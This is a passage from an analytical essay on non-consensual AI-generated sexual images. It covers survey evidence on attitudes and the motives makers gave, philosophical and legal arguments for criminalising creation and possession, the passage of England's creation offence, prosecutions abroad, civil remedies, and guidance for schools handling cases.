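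Only 14% of respondents to the Crest survey knew about the legislation on deepfakes then in force. This figure measures whether people had heard of the law, not whether they could have guessed what it said. In April 2025, anyone who believed it was legal in England to create a synthetic sexual image of an adult was right, because the creation offence was still ten months away, so a survey should not have counted that belief as a mistake.

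The child-protection charity Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Most knew that making deepfake nudes was illegal, but 20% of the teenagers thought it was legal to make them of someone else, including another minor, according to Thorn's *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes*. That is a dangerous mistake if the picture is of a classmate, because keeping the file may well be a serious federal crime. The law on pictures of adults varies by state, and in some states the 20% would have been correct.

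People also make the opposite mistake. In the study by Brigham and colleagues, a few respondents said that making a fake video was slander, libel or fraud, although a video that nobody else sees can't ordinarily be any of these. Others likened it to sexual assault. They probably reasoned that something so plainly wrong must already be illegal.

None of these surveys both asked the same people about several acts and compared their answers with the law where they lived. So we don't know how often people confuse the law on creating these images with the law on sharing them, the confusion most likely to matter to the person accused or the person depicted.

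### Why makers thought it was acceptable

In the 2026 survey, people who had made sexual deepfakes most often said they wanted to try out the technology or show off. Those who had shared them most often said they did it for fun or as a joke. But 22% of makers and 26% of sharers said they wanted to destroy the reputation of the person depicted, and 12% of makers and 20% of sharers said they did it for money. These percentages are based on a few hundred people at most, and malice is harder to admit to than fun, so it may be underreported.

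*Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* describes ten makers more fully, drawing on the same Australian interviews as the accounts of Taylor, Stella and Kim. The eight men and two women were aged 22 to 53. "Nova" described a "little God like buzz" at being able to create such a thing. "Louis" said his friends were in awe of his skill, and that nobody told him not to send the pictures.

Most of the creators agreed that sexual deepfakes can do harm, but thought that theirs hadn't. "Idris" thought a fake was harmful if it was meant to look real and ruin someone, but not if it was "clearly done as a joke". He had made his to mock a male friend for seeming gay. His distinction has some merit, since an obvious fake is less likely to get someone fired. But it ignores the harm to his friend, because the joke depended on humiliating him.

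"Deon" belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited and shared pictures of another member's former girlfriend. A couple of them had doubts, but the rest decided that she was "fair game" because she had posted the originals on OnlyFans. They treated her consent to one use of her pictures as consent to any use, though Deon also admitted that the group "didn't really care" about her side of it.

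"Eugene" and "Jesse" wanted revenge on former partners and chose sexual images because these would hurt them. Neither man claimed that his images were harmless. Eugene said that his ex had cheated on him and deserved it. Jesse sent his images to WhatsApp groups at work and to a group that included his former partner's adult daughter. He later said he was surprised at how far he had gone, but he also called the pictures "art".

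All ten had also shared images, so they can't tell us how a man who kept his images private would justify making them. Harper, one of the psychologists behind the earlier experiment, thinks such men may be common. In that study, men who were willing to create deepfake pornography tended not to want to share it, and Harper concluded that they would mostly use it for their own satisfaction, according to PsyPost's *New research links deepfake to psychopathic tendencies*. But the study measured only what people said they might do, and a man who intends to keep an image private may later share it to impress a friend.

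### How far to trust the answers

Survey results can depend heavily on how a question is worded. In the Crest survey, 92% of respondents agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful, but most thought having a phone stolen was more harmful. Read separately, the two results give very different impressions of how seriously the public takes these images.

Neutral answers cause similar problems. Paul's report on the Crest survey for the radio station LBC began by saying that one in four people think there is nothing wrong with sharing deepfake pornography. That figure includes people who felt neutral, as Paul went on to explain. Some of them may not have understood the question or may never have thought about it. Headlines about what "one in four people" think also generalise the results to the wider population. Crest Advisory matched its sample to the population by sex, age, ethnicity and region,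 but told the regulator Ofcom that it was "not appropriate to generalise the results" in this way.

People also under-report what they have done. Only 2% of the young people in Thorn's survey admitted to making deepfake nudes, and teenagers have good reason to keep quiet about it. Even honest people predict their own behaviour badly. In the same survey, 62% of those who had never been targeted said they would tell a parent if they were, but only 34% of those who had been targeted had told one.

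It is hard to say whether more people are making or sharing sexual deepfakes. The ten-country survey found that 1.8% of adults had made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake pornographic video. The 2026 figure was higher, at 3.2%, but that survey covered only three countries and counted photographs as well as videos. Among Americans, the figure was 2.6% in both surveys. Either the spread of easy-to-use tools had changed little there, or fewer of the people who used them were willing to say so.

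Even a perfect survey would not settle whether making these images is wrong. If it did, the same act could be wrong in one country and innocent in another just because people there answered differently. But the answers still matter morally. Brigham and colleagues asked people about videos of *themselves*, and the great majority objected. A man who makes a sexual image of a colleague without asking therefore can't plausibly say he assumed she wouldn't mind, unless he had some particular reason to think she differed from most people.

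### Was Öhman right about most people?

At least four in five of the Americans surveyed objected to each of the sexual videos, including those made for the maker's own pleasure. The researchers had told them to assume that the person depicted didn't know the video existed. Kirkpatrick wrote of a stalemate of intuitions over private images, but far more of these respondents objected than didn't.

The reason participants gave most often for objecting was that they hadn't consented, which is just as true of a video nobody will ever find. One wrote that "my body and how it looks belongs to me". Some also worried about their reputation, but Öhman's conditions assume that the video never gets out. Most didn't object to sexual images in general. Of the 154 people who rated a partner's secret synthetic sexual video, none thought it totally acceptable, but 116 thought it totally acceptable for a couple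 to make real intimate images together by agreement.

Still, nobody told the respondents that the file could never leak, so they weren't judging quite the case that Öhman described. His dilemma also depends on people excusing fantasy while condemning the image. Having the same people rate a fantasy, a pencil drawing and an AI image, all equally private, would test this, but researchers do not seem to have tried it. The closest evidence comes from one respondent who grouped a sexual video that a stranger made for pleasure with fantasy. The respondent would have preferred that the stranger not make it, but added that nobody can stop others from fantasising, writing their fantasies down "or drawing a picture".

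The surveys also revealed a harm of secret images that is missing from Öhman's example, in which A never suspects anything. Women know that the tools exist, and six in ten people in the Crest survey, women more than men, were worried about someone making a deepfake of them. A Danish woman told Umbach and colleagues that it was hard not to wonder whether she was already a victim "without knowing it". People would worry much less if they could trust one another not to make such images, though no single hidden image causes the worry.

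## Deciding whether a wrong should be made a crime

Most people in the surveys think it is wrong to make a synthetic sexual image of someone without consent. That alone isn't a reason to imprison anyone for it. Many people also condemn adultery, but few of them want the police to deal with it. A criminal case can lead to an arrest, a search of the accused person's phone and a criminal record that lasts for years, so lawmakers need a way to tell which wrongs deserve that response.

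### Harm and offence

The best-known test comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which argues that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, never just for the adult's own good or because others disapprove. Even when an act harms others, Mill thought lawmakers must still ask whether a law against it would do more good than damage.

Sharing an AI-generated sexual image clearly meets Mill's test of harm to others. Creating one privately is a harder case, because a woman who never learns of the image may be no worse off. But Mill also let society act against a "definite risk of damage", and an ordinary file can leak. The law bans drink-driving on the same ground, even when no one crashes. On this view, a man who encrypts an image and soon deletes it has done little that concerns the law, but a statute could hardly exempt him, because every defendant would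 claim to have been careful.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's test in *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (four volumes, 1984–1988). He defined harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests, and argued that people can be harmed without knowing it, for example when a lie ruins their reputation among people they will never meet. So a woman whose image circulates in a group chat is harmed even if she never hears of the chat. An image seen by no one but its maker harms her only if she has an interest in controlling her likeness, which Kirkpatrick asserts and the sceptics doubt.

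Feinberg added a second ground for criminal law, serious offence, meaning disgust, shame or similar distress that people can't reasonably avoid. An image offends nobody while it stays hidden. Feinberg was wary of punishing people because others are upset merely by knowing what they do in private, but he took that distress more seriously when the upset person had a personal grievance, as a woman does when she discovers an image of herself.

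The last volume, *Harmless Wrongdoing*, is about whether the law may punish acts that are wrong but neither harm nor offend anyone. Feinberg accepted that such acts exist but thought they almost never justify punishment. A follower of Feinberg who thinks privately creating a sexual image with AI is this kind of act will therefore probably oppose making it a crime, unless the risk of a leak is enough for the harm principle to apply.

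### Shared morals and public wrongs

The English judge Patrick Devlin rejected this approach. In 1957 an official committee had recommended legalising private homosexual acts between men. In a 1959 lecture, later included in *The Enforcement of Morals*, Devlin argued that a shared morality holds a society together, so society may defend it by law, as it defends itself against treason. His guide was what an ordinary juror would find intolerable, although he also wanted the law to respect privacy as far as possible. Judging by the surveys, creating these images in private might well meet that standard.

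But Devlin's test can justify punishing almost any unpopular minority. In *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963), Hart replied that Devlin had no evidence that societies collapse when people depart from accepted sexual morals. A society usually survives a change in its morals. Hart also thought that punishing people for the distress others feel at the thought of their conduct comes close to punishing them because others object.

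Hart's second point is a weak reason to dismiss women's worry about hidden images, because a woman with this worry is concerned about what a man may be doing with her picture without her agreement. A neighbour who is upset that two men sleep together is objecting to something the men have agreed to do with each other.

In *The Realm of Criminal Law* (2018) and earlier work, the legal philosopher Antony Duff treats crimes as public wrongs. A public wrong may injure only one person, but it properly concerns all citizens, who can call the wrongdoer to account. A husband's affair may hurt his wife more than a burglary would, yet he answers for it to her and not to the state. Police once treated domestic violence as the couple's own business too, and most people now see that as a serious mistake.

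Private creation seems more like the violence than the affair. A sceptic will say that a picture in a locked folder is nobody else's business, like an unkind entry in a diary, but secret filming seems a closer comparison. The woman usually can't deal with the maker herself, because she doesn't know about him, and everyone who has ever posted a photograph is exposed to the same treatment. That gives citizens a shared reason to care. For Duff, it is still only a reason to criminalise, which the drawbacks of a law may outweigh.

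### Why the Law Commission said no

In 2019, the Ministry of Justice asked England's Law Commission, an independent law reform body, to review this area, according to the Commission's *Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent*. In July 2022, the Commission recommended offences of taking and sharing intimate images without consent, including sharing synthetic ones, but no offence of making synthetic ones. The summary of its final report explains that most of the harm comes when someone shares the image or threatens to.

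Allen (2022) set out and attacked the full report's further reasons in *Deepfake porn and the Law Commission's final report on intimate image abuse*. The Commission accepted that making an image violates the sexual autonomy of the person shown. But it thought that someone who doesn't know about the image suffers little or no harm, and that criminalising the making of such images would therefore interfere too much with the maker's freedom of expression.

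Allen found this inconsistent, because the Commission also said that prosecutors should not have to prove harm in intimate image cases. But the two positions don't quite contradict each other. Lawmakers ban speeding because it tends to hurt people, yet a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that a speeding driver hurt anyone. The Commission could likewise say that sharing these images is usually harmful and making them usually isn't.

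Allen's argument about hidden cameras is stronger. The Commission wanted to punish someone who secretly photographs a naked woman, even if she never finds out. So a woman's ignorance can't be what excuses someone who makes a synthetic image of her. The Commission answered that taking a picture invades privacy more tangibly, since a camera records her real body. Many people in the ten-country survey agreed. But this shows only that making a synthetic image is less serious than taking a real one, and a less serious wrong can still be a crime with a lighter penalty.

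### From motive to consent

In April 2024, the Conservative government overruled the Commission and announced an offence of creating sexually explicit deepfakes, punishable by an unlimited fine (UK government, *Government cracks down on ‘deepfakes’ creation*, 2024). The offence would have covered people who never meant to share the image but wanted to cause "alarm, humiliation, or distress" (BBC, *Creating sexually explicit deepfakes to become a criminal offence*). A general election came before Parliament could pass it.

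Labour, which had also promised to ban the creation of these images, won the election. In December 2024 Charlotte Owen, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced a bill under which the offence depended only on lack of consent. The minister, Lord Ponsonby, declined to support it. When Owen asked whether the government's version would require proof of intent, he answered that victims never have to prove intent, because that is the job of the police and prosecutors (Parallel Parliament's *Non-Consensual Sexually Explicit Images and Videos (Offences) Bill* (2024), a copy of the official record). He was right about whose job it is, but his answer missed the point, because the victim's case still fails if prosecutors can't prove intent.

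The government's draft, which Ponsonby put before the Lords on 28 January 2025, would have required a prosecutor to show that the maker wanted to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or acted for someone's sexual gratification. The maximum penalty was a fine. At the time, the government was also planning an offence of *taking* intimate pictures that required no motive, according to a ministerial statement in Hansard, Parliament's official record. The Law Commission had warned against motive tests in 2022, since people also abuse intimate images as a joke, for money or for status. In the 2026 survey of three countries, makers most often said they wanted to try out the technology or show off, and either reason would have given a defendant a plausible answer to a charge under the government's draft.

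Ponsonby, the minister, introduced the draft but abandoned it. Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day) (Continued)* (2025) records that he promised a new version based on consent, in which the only intent to be proved would be the intent to create the image. Lord Pannick, a barrister, said that any further test would let defendants offer "all sorts of spurious explanations". Lord Browne read out a briefing in which Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, argued that creating an image harms women even if nobody shares it.

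The two sides then disagreed over the details. On 5 February the government still wanted the maximum penalty to be a fine, because a man who also threatened his victim would face other charges. Owen said the law would then impose "a heavier punishment for fly-tipping than for the violation of my consent", fly-tipping being the illegal dumping of rubbish (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* debate (2025)). The final Act allows prison sentences. It also covers requests for such images, a provision Owen had pressed for since the summer of 2024. That campaign drew on the case of a woman called Jodie, whose best friend had posted clothed pictures of her on forums and asked strangers to turn them into pornography.

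The government kept the defence of "reasonable excuse" against Owen's wishes, although Pannick could not think of a single good excuse for making such an image without consent. Owen feared that a defendant would claim an artistic purpose, and peers were still arguing about the defence in May 2025. An artist who could have asked the sitter for consent shouldn't need it. The defence seems to have few honest uses, though a police officer might need it when reconstructing an image as evidence.

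*The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) proposed going further and imposing strict liability, so that the only question would be whether the person shown had consented. A man could then be convicted even if his partner had misled him about whose photograph he was using. Parliament's version, under which he is not guilty if he reasonably believed that the person consented, seems fairer and almost as protective.

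### A new kind of voyeurism

McGlynn and Toparlak make the fullest argument for a creation offence in *The ‘new voyeurism’*. Most legal systems punish a man who secretly watches or films a woman undressing, even if she never finds out and he shows no one. McGlynn and Toparlak argue that software now lets him do much the same thing without being in the room, so the law should treat him the same way.

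Making a sexual image of a real woman with AI is comparable to voyeurism if voyeurism is wrong because a man gives himself a sexual view of a particular woman that she chose not to give him. If voyeurism is instead wrong because it exposes private facts about her body, the comparison fails, since the software doesn't have those facts.

McGlynn and Toparlak also argue that the image is itself a threat, since its owner can send it to anyone in seconds. Owen made the point that a woman who knows her partner has made such images may be afraid to leave him, even if he has never mentioned sharing them. This is a strong reason for a creation offence, because an offence of threatening to share doesn't cover a man who says nothing.

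Their other main argument is that criminal law sends a message. On this view, people learn from a ban that the conduct is wrong, and take the lack of a ban as a sign that it is acceptable. The software supplier's reassurance to users in the Hong Kong case suggests that people do reason this way. But sending a message is a poor reason to punish someone who doesn't otherwise deserve it, and it only works if people know about the law. Few people in the Crest survey had heard of the deepfake laws then in force.

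Suppliers may respond to proposed criminal laws more than users do. After ministers announced the first English proposal in 2024, the largest website for sexual deepfakes blocked visitors from Britain before Parliament had passed a law.

### Objections to a creation offence

The Law Commission gave weight to the maker's freedom of expression, and American courts would give it more. Allen replies that women also lose freedom of expression if they stop posting pictures for fear of what men will do with them. For private creation, a simpler reply is that an image nobody else will see expresses nothing to anyone, so banning it takes nothing away from public debate. The remaining objection is closer to freedom of thought, the concern behind *Stanley v. Georgia*. That concern deserves respect, but a man remains free to imagine, describe or write whatever he likes about his colleague. The English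 law stops him only from producing a realistic picture of her.

**Intrusion into the home.** To prove that someone made an image, the police usually have to search his devices, which hold most of his private life. The Centre for Free Expression's *Indicting Deepfakes* (2023) warns that treating such images as sexual violence leads to more surveillance and punishment of "racialized and marginalized men". This objection is serious, since searches can harm innocent people too, but a new offence need not bring new police powers. Police should need a specific complaint and the ordinary legal grounds for a search, as they do when someone reports a hidden camera in a bathroom. A law that made companies scan every private device for these images would be a separate and much worse proposal.

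Most makers will never be caught. The broadcaster Cathy Newman, who found a sexual deepfake of herself during an investigation for Channel 4, told the BBC that a British law might have no effect on whoever made it. Allen answers that an offence at least gives victims an option. That is true for women who find out, like those in Hong Kong. But rare detection is a reason not to expect much deterrence, and not to compensate with very harsh sentences for the few who are caught.

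Young people make many of these images, often without much thought, and Ponsonby acknowledged the concern about drawing children into the criminal justice system. But the new offence in England changes little for them. The UK government explained that the law already covered images of under-18s, so the offence mainly adds cases where a pupil makes an image of a teacher. Prosecutors can also decide that a case isn't worth bringing to court, and they usually should when it is a child's first offence and the child shared nothing.

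McGlynn accepts some of the general worry about using criminal law for social problems, writing in Durham University's *Deepfake porn* (2024) that criminal justice is not the only or even the main answer to sexual violence. But McGlynn also writes that the law has long punished harms to women too little. This is a reason to take the wrong seriously, though it doesn't show that any particular offence is well drafted.

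None of these objections alone rules out a creation offence, but they support keeping it modest, with consent as the test, a low maximum sentence and no special search powers. England's offence is roughly like this.

### Whether possession should follow

The Law Commission opposed making it a crime to possess real intimate images of adults, and its reasons also apply to synthetic images, even if making them is a crime. People forget where their devices store copies. Someone who kept a picture from an old relationship is usually less to blame than someone who spreads it. The police recorded at least 28,201 reports of people disclosing private sexual images between April 2015 and December 2021, and could not act on every report of possession as well.

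The reply is that the person shown never consented to a synthetic image, whereas an image kept from an old relationship began innocently. South Korea accepts that reasoning and punishes anyone who knowingly keeps a synthetic image. But under such a law, a student who never gets round to deleting an image that a friend sent him unasked would be a criminal. A narrower offence, such as refusing to delete an image after the person shown has asked, would avoid this.

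Courts can also deal with the maker's own copies when they sentence him. Owen described a woman whose former boyfriend was charged with sharing her pictures. The police told her that they had to return his devices with the pictures still on them. The 2026 Act responds to cases like hers by requiring a court to give reasons if it could order an offender to delete images but decides not to, according to the *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. For adults, that meets most of the need for a possession offence without criminalising the forgetful student.

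### What the prosecutions show

South Korea has the most experience. Its police recorded 180 reports of sexual deepfake crimes in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024. Of the 682 suspects they caught in 2024, 548 were teenagers, including 104 who were under 14 and too young for criminal punishment.

The rise doesn't show that tough laws fail, because the law became tougher only in October 2024 and most of these cases fell under the old one. Increased reporting may also explain part of the rise. That August, the press had exposed chat groups that traded images of women and girls sorted by school, and many victims checked and came forward. The totals also combine creation with sharing. A later fall in reports would not prove that the new law deterred anyone either, since makers might have become better at hiding.

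The age figures are more informative. Teenagers are caught more easily because they show images to classmates who tell a teacher. Even so, a country that bans creating these images should expect many of its suspects to be children and plan for that.

Individual cases show how courts can apply such a law. The doctoral student in Seoul was sentenced to 18 months, although his lawyer said there was no evidence of sharing. Dutch law also covers making and keeping sexual images. A court there first applied it to a deepfake in November 2023 and sentenced the man to 180 hours of community service, but he had also distributed the video. England's offence is ten months old, which is too new to judge.

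The best evidence for deterrence may be a 2017 survey by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American charity, in which most people who admitted to image-based abuse said that criminal penalties might have stopped them. Their answers were guesses made after the fact, and concerned real images rather than synthetic ones. Nobody has yet shown that making it a crime to create synthetic sexual images reduces the number people make. The case for such a law therefore has to rest mainly on whether makers deserve punishment and whether victims need the option of prosecution.

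### Remedies short of a crime

A lawmaker who doubts that case, or wants something quicker, has other options. The table shows which of them would have covered the conduct of X, the Hong Kong student, if he had been subject to them. This assumes that he made the images and showed them to nobody.

| Rule | Would it have reached X? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Creation offence based on consent | Yes | Somebody has to find the images |
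| Creation offence requiring a motive | Probably | A prosecutor must prove why he made them |
| Possession offence | Yes, while he kept the files | It also catches careless recipients |
| Civil claim for misuse of private information | Doubtful | He disclosed nothing |
| Civil claim for false sexual depiction | Yes, if the claim doesn't require publication | The women must pay for a lawsuit |
| Takedown duty on platforms | No | There was nothing online to remove |
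| Ban on supplying the tools | Only indirectly | Suppliers can operate from abroad |
| University discipline | Yes, if the rules cover private conduct towards students | It can't reach someone who leaves |

Civil law has advantages over criminal law. The woman decides whether to bring the case, she has to prove it only on the balance of probabilities, and any money goes to her. *Don't Believe Your Eyes* (2023) argues that American victims should rely on civil law, because the criminal laws are a patchwork and local police often have other priorities or blame the victim. But a lawsuit is expensive, and a defendant with no savings, such as a student, can't pay much in damages.

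The type of claim also matters. The Court of Appeal made clear in *McKennitt v Ash* (2006) that English law allows claims for misuse of private information even if the information is false, so a fake is not automatically excluded. But these claims usually concern disclosure, and American claims for putting someone in a "false light" require publicity. The new statutory claim that Hargreaves proposed for Hong Kong would suit X's case much better. McGlynn also wants civil courts to be able to order deletion, which might have mattered more to the women than money.

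Takedown duties help people like Janice, whose images others already had, more than they help the women on X's laptop, but speed still matters. IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn* quotes Hanna Basha, a lawyer for victims, on Britain's 48-hour limit: "Why 48 hours and not 24 or even 12?" Basha added that many victims can't find where to report an image.

Rules on tools are the only remedy in the table that could have prevented the images without anyone having to discover them. X reportedly used free online software, and people often won't bother to make an image if it takes skill and patience. The rules can't stop someone who already has the software on his own computer, so they work best alongside a rule aimed at the user.

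Discipline was the most readily available remedy. An employer or university can ban its members from making sexual images of one another without consent, and it needs no new statute to do so. It can separate the people involved within days, whereas a prosecution takes months. It can also act on conduct that the criminal law doesn't cover. But HKU reportedly had doubts about what its disciplinary committee could hear, which suggests that institutions should write the rule down before they need it.

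## Responding to a case in a school and teaching the difference

Many schools still have no such rule, or have one that their teachers have never read. *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, November 2026) reports survey data from the trade newspaper Education Week showing that many American educators don't know much about the risk of deepfakes.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, collected more detailed figures in summer 2024 from 1,316 high-school students, 1,006 teachers and 1,028 parents. According to *In Deep Trouble* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2024), 15% of the students and 11% of the teachers had heard of a synthetic sexual image of someone at their school in the past year. These percentages don't show how many students were victims, since a whole year group may hear about one picture. Six in ten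 teachers were not aware of their school sharing any policy on intimate images with staff. Only 13% had learned in training whom to tell about a synthetic image, and only 9% had learned how to talk to the families.

Among teachers who knew of an incident at their school, 80% said the school had done something about the threat, compared with 38% of other teachers. Laird and colleagues conclude that schools write policies only after an incident. They are probably right, though teachers whose schools have trained them are also more likely to notice one.

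Of the teachers who knew of a synthetic image at their school, 71% said the school had referred a student to the police, expelled one or imposed a long suspension. Only one student in ten said their school had offered victims help with counselling, removing images or going to the police, but most of the students weren't describing schools that had had a case, so the gap between these figures overstates the difference. Even so, only 36% of teachers thought their school had a fair process for supporting victims.

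Other surveys cover broader problems. *Students are using AI to mock and humiliate teachers* (2026) reports that 13% of American principals, and 22% of those in high schools, had dealt with bullying that involved deepfakes. TeenAegis, a website for parents, gives a similar figure of one in five secondary schools, which it attributes to the research institute RAND. Such bullying need not be sexual. *Two in five heads deal with manipulated pupil images* (Lucas, 2026) reports that 49% of 500 headteachers in Britain told the safeguarding company Aidos they had dealt with a pupil's image being misused, manipulated or used for blackmail.

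*Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) draws on 52 interviews by Stanford researchers and on documents from four school districts. Most schools weren't discussing "nudify" apps with pupils, and teachers generally had no training in how to handle a case. The study is better evidence of how responses go wrong than of how often they do, because the researchers interviewed one teacher and no school leaders, and chose the districts from news reports of incidents.

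SaferNet Brasil, an internet safety organisation, surveyed 679 young people, mostly aged 16 to 21. About 40% had seen sexual deepfakes circulate in their school, but only 19% believed the school would know how to respond, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Sexual Deepfakes in Schools and the Challenges of Reporting Abuse* (2026). The sample wasn't representative. Some feared that staff would blame the victim or fail to understand the technology. Principals may not realise how many pupils keep quiet. RAND's *Building More Trust in School Threat Reporting*, which covered safety threats in general, found that virtually all American principals were confident that students would report threats, but young people's answers were strikingly different.

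### The first hours

Schools in England, the United States and Australia work under different rules, but staff in all three should follow much the same order: protect the pupil shown, leave the image alone, record who did what, report the case, get copies removed, apply the school's rules and support everyone involved. English schools have detailed government advice, *Sharing nudes and semi-nudes*, which has covered AI-generated images since 2024. American schools must combine state law, federal rules on sex discrimination and district policy. In Australia, the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, publishes a toolkit for schools, and each state adds its own procedures.

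A school can hurt the pupil shown just by the way it contacts her. At Westfield High School in New Jersey, staff called the targeted girls out over the intercom, as Banerji (2024), in *Why Schools Need to Wake Up to the Threat of AI ‘Deepfakes’*, described, and so told everyone who was in the pictures. One trained person should handle the case quietly. At Buffalo Grove High School in Illinois, an associate principal has that job, according to Banerji (2026), in *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?*

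The girl may beg the school not to tell her parents. Staff should take her wish seriously, because she has just lost control over who knows. But her parents can look after her in the evenings and at weekends, when the school can't. The English advice is also that staff should normally involve parents unless that would put her at risk. Staff can at least let her decide who tells them, and how.

If the girl in the images shares lessons with the accused boy, one of them may have to move. Moving him before the facts are known is hard on him if he is innocent. Moving her is often easier to arrange, and she may ask for it, but then she misses lessons because of what somebody did to her. It is usually fairer to teach him elsewhere for a few days and record this as a precaution rather than a punishment. At the University of Hong Kong, the women had to keep sharing classrooms with X.

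Staff should not ask to see the picture. In 2008 an assistant principal in Virginia kept a copy of a pupil's nude picture as evidence, and prosecutors charged him with possessing child pornography. A judge dismissed the case the following year. Under the English advice, staff should not view, copy, save or forward such an image, or ask a pupil to send it. The designated safeguarding lead, the senior member of staff responsible for child protection, may look at it in rare cases, for example if there is no other way to decide whether to call the police.

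If three pupils separately describe the same picture, the school has good evidence without looking at it, and the police can examine the phone. This weakens the argument that the school should look at the picture to avoid punishing someone over a rumour.

The pupil shown in the image will probably want it deleted immediately, and someone can forward it while it stays on a phone. But deleting it may destroy evidence she needs later. In England, staff should not delete the image or tell a pupil to delete it until the safeguarding lead has decided whether to involve the police. In the meantime, staff can have the phone switched off and lock it away.

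A useful record lists separately who made the image, who asked for it, who saw it, who kept it and who passed it on, with times and account names. Staff then have to decide whether to question pupils at once or leave that to the police. If they wait, messages can disappear and friends can agree on a story. But an anxious teacher may ask leading questions, and a 14-year-old may confess to a serious crime with no parent in the room. A short conversation about who has the image and where it went is usually enough on the first day.

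### Telling the police and removing copies

English schools should refer a case to the police or social services immediately if an adult is involved, if someone is blackmailing a child, or if a child is in immediate danger. They can deal with some minor cases themselves, but an image that someone made of a pupil without asking her is much harder to treat as minor than the typical case, a picture she took of herself and sent willingly. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also creates a duty for people who work with children in England to report suspected child sexual abuse, and schools should check whether it applies yet.

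Most American states require school staff to report suspected child sexual abuse. Pfefferkorn found that many staff can't tell whether the requirement covers synthetic images. These laws count using a child to produce sexual material as sexual abuse, but someone who alters a girl's photograph doesn't involve her in making the image.

If the law is unclear, the school has to decide for itself whether to report. Reporting may involve the police with a 13-year-old who did something stupid, and the girl shown may not want that. But if the school doesn't report, evidence disappears and other victims may never find out. Some schools that failed to report have also faced police inquiries and lawsuits. Reporting seems the better choice. State laws protect people who report in good faith, and a prosecutor can still decide not to bring charges. Pfefferkorn found that criminal charges against children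 over such images appear rare in the United States, although 38% of the teachers in the 2024 survey who knew of an incident said the school had referred a student to the police.

Several services help children get images removed. In Britain, Report Remove received 420 reports of suspected fake or altered sexual images in the first half of 2026, more than the 397 it received in all of 2025, according to Children of the Digital Age. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs Take It Down, which makes a digital fingerprint of a picture on the child's device, so the child doesn't have to send the picture to anyone. Participating platforms can then look for copies. In Australia, the eSafety Commissioner can order a platform to remove an intimate image within 24 hours.

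Creating a fingerprint requires the file, though, and a girl shown in a synthetic image may never have had a copy. She can still report the account or web address where it appeared, so staff should record these before asking anyone to remove the page. None of these services can delete a picture from a classmate's phone, so the school needs pupils and their parents to help with that once the police agree.

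### Punishing what the law allows

Suppose an English sixth-former receives a synthetic sexual image of an adult teacher without asking for it, and keeps it. He has committed no offence by keeping it, but his school can still punish him. Schools punish cheating and cruelty that would never reach a court, because they have to maintain a place where everyone can learn and work. They also need less evidence than a criminal court, since the worst they can do to a pupil is expel him.

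In England, the Education and Inspections Act 2006 lets heads of state schools regulate what pupils do off the premises, as far as is reasonable. Any penalty must take account of the pupil's age and any special educational needs. Private schools' authority comes mainly from their contract with the parents.

American public schools also have to respect the First Amendment. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled for a cheerleader whom a Pennsylvania school had punished for a rude Snapchat message she sent off campus on a weekend. But the Court said schools may still have an interest in regulating some off-campus conduct, including serious bullying or harassment of particular people. A synthetic nude of a classmate that spreads among pupils fits that description much better than the cheerleader's message did.

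Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education, requires schools to respond to sexual harassment. In an exercise for schools, the Future of Privacy Forum (2025), a privacy think tank, reminds them to address off-campus behaviour that creates a "hostile environment" in school. The extent of this duty is less certain than when Laird and colleagues wrote, because a federal court struck down the broader 2024 rules in January 2025. Under the 2020 rules that came back into force, harassment by another pupil must normally be severe, pervasive and offensive enough to deny the victim equal access to education, and must happen in a setting the school controls. If an image falls outside those rules, the school can still apply its own code of conduct.

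It helps if a school's code of conduct mentions AI-generated sexual images. Illinois now directs all its schools to cover deepfakes in their cyberbullying policies, and Daniel Krause, a principal there, told Banerji that this would prevent arguments about whether the policy applied. A school whose code doesn't mention these images can usually apply a general rule against harassment. But if its rules mention only "sharing", a pupil who made an image and showed it to nobody can fairly complain that the school never told him that making one was against the rules.

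The accused pupil is also entitled to a hearing. Since 1975, American public schools have had to tell a pupil what he is accused of and listen to his side before even a short suspension. That is good practice anywhere, especially when much of the evidence is gossip and someone may have used another pupil's phone.

The hardest case for a school is one where a boy uses AI at home to make a sexual image of a classmate and never shows it to anyone, but she finds out, for example because his sister sees it and tells her. Schools shouldn't police what pupils do at home, and nothing happened on school premises, but the girl now has to sit near him every day. If she is under 18, the school should treat the image as a child protection matter, whatever its own rules say. It can separate the two pupils without finding him guilty of anything. Whether it should also punish him depends on whether its rules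 prohibited making such images and on how the discovery has affected her schooling.

### Two schools that failed the pupils shown

In November 2023 someone used a state tip line to warn Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania, that a student was making synthetic nudes of girls. The school didn't tell the police, who didn't begin investigating until mid-2024. They found images of dozens of girls. Parents threatened to sue, students walked out of class, and the head of the school and the president of its board left in November 2024. In December, prosecutors announced juvenile charges against two students, who had allegedly shared the images with each other on the chat service Discord, according to LearnSafe, a company that sells monitoring software to schools.

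The district attorney did not charge the school's leaders, because state law had not clearly required them to report. But for about six months, nobody with the power to seize a phone was looking for the images, which is why a school shouldn't base its decision to report only on whether the law requires it.

The second school, a middle school in Louisiana, had the opposite difficulty. In August 2025, girls there told staff that synthetic nudes of them were circulating on Snapchat, where messages disappear after people view them. LearnSafe reports that the school found no evidence and took no action. Then a 13-year-old girl depicted in the images saw a boy on the school bus showing one to another pupil. She hit him, and the school expelled her.

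The police later charged two boys with spreading the images. Education Week (2025) reported that this was believed to be the first prosecution under the state's new law on such images. The girl spent more than two months out of her school. Her family appealed, and in November the school board let her return on probation.

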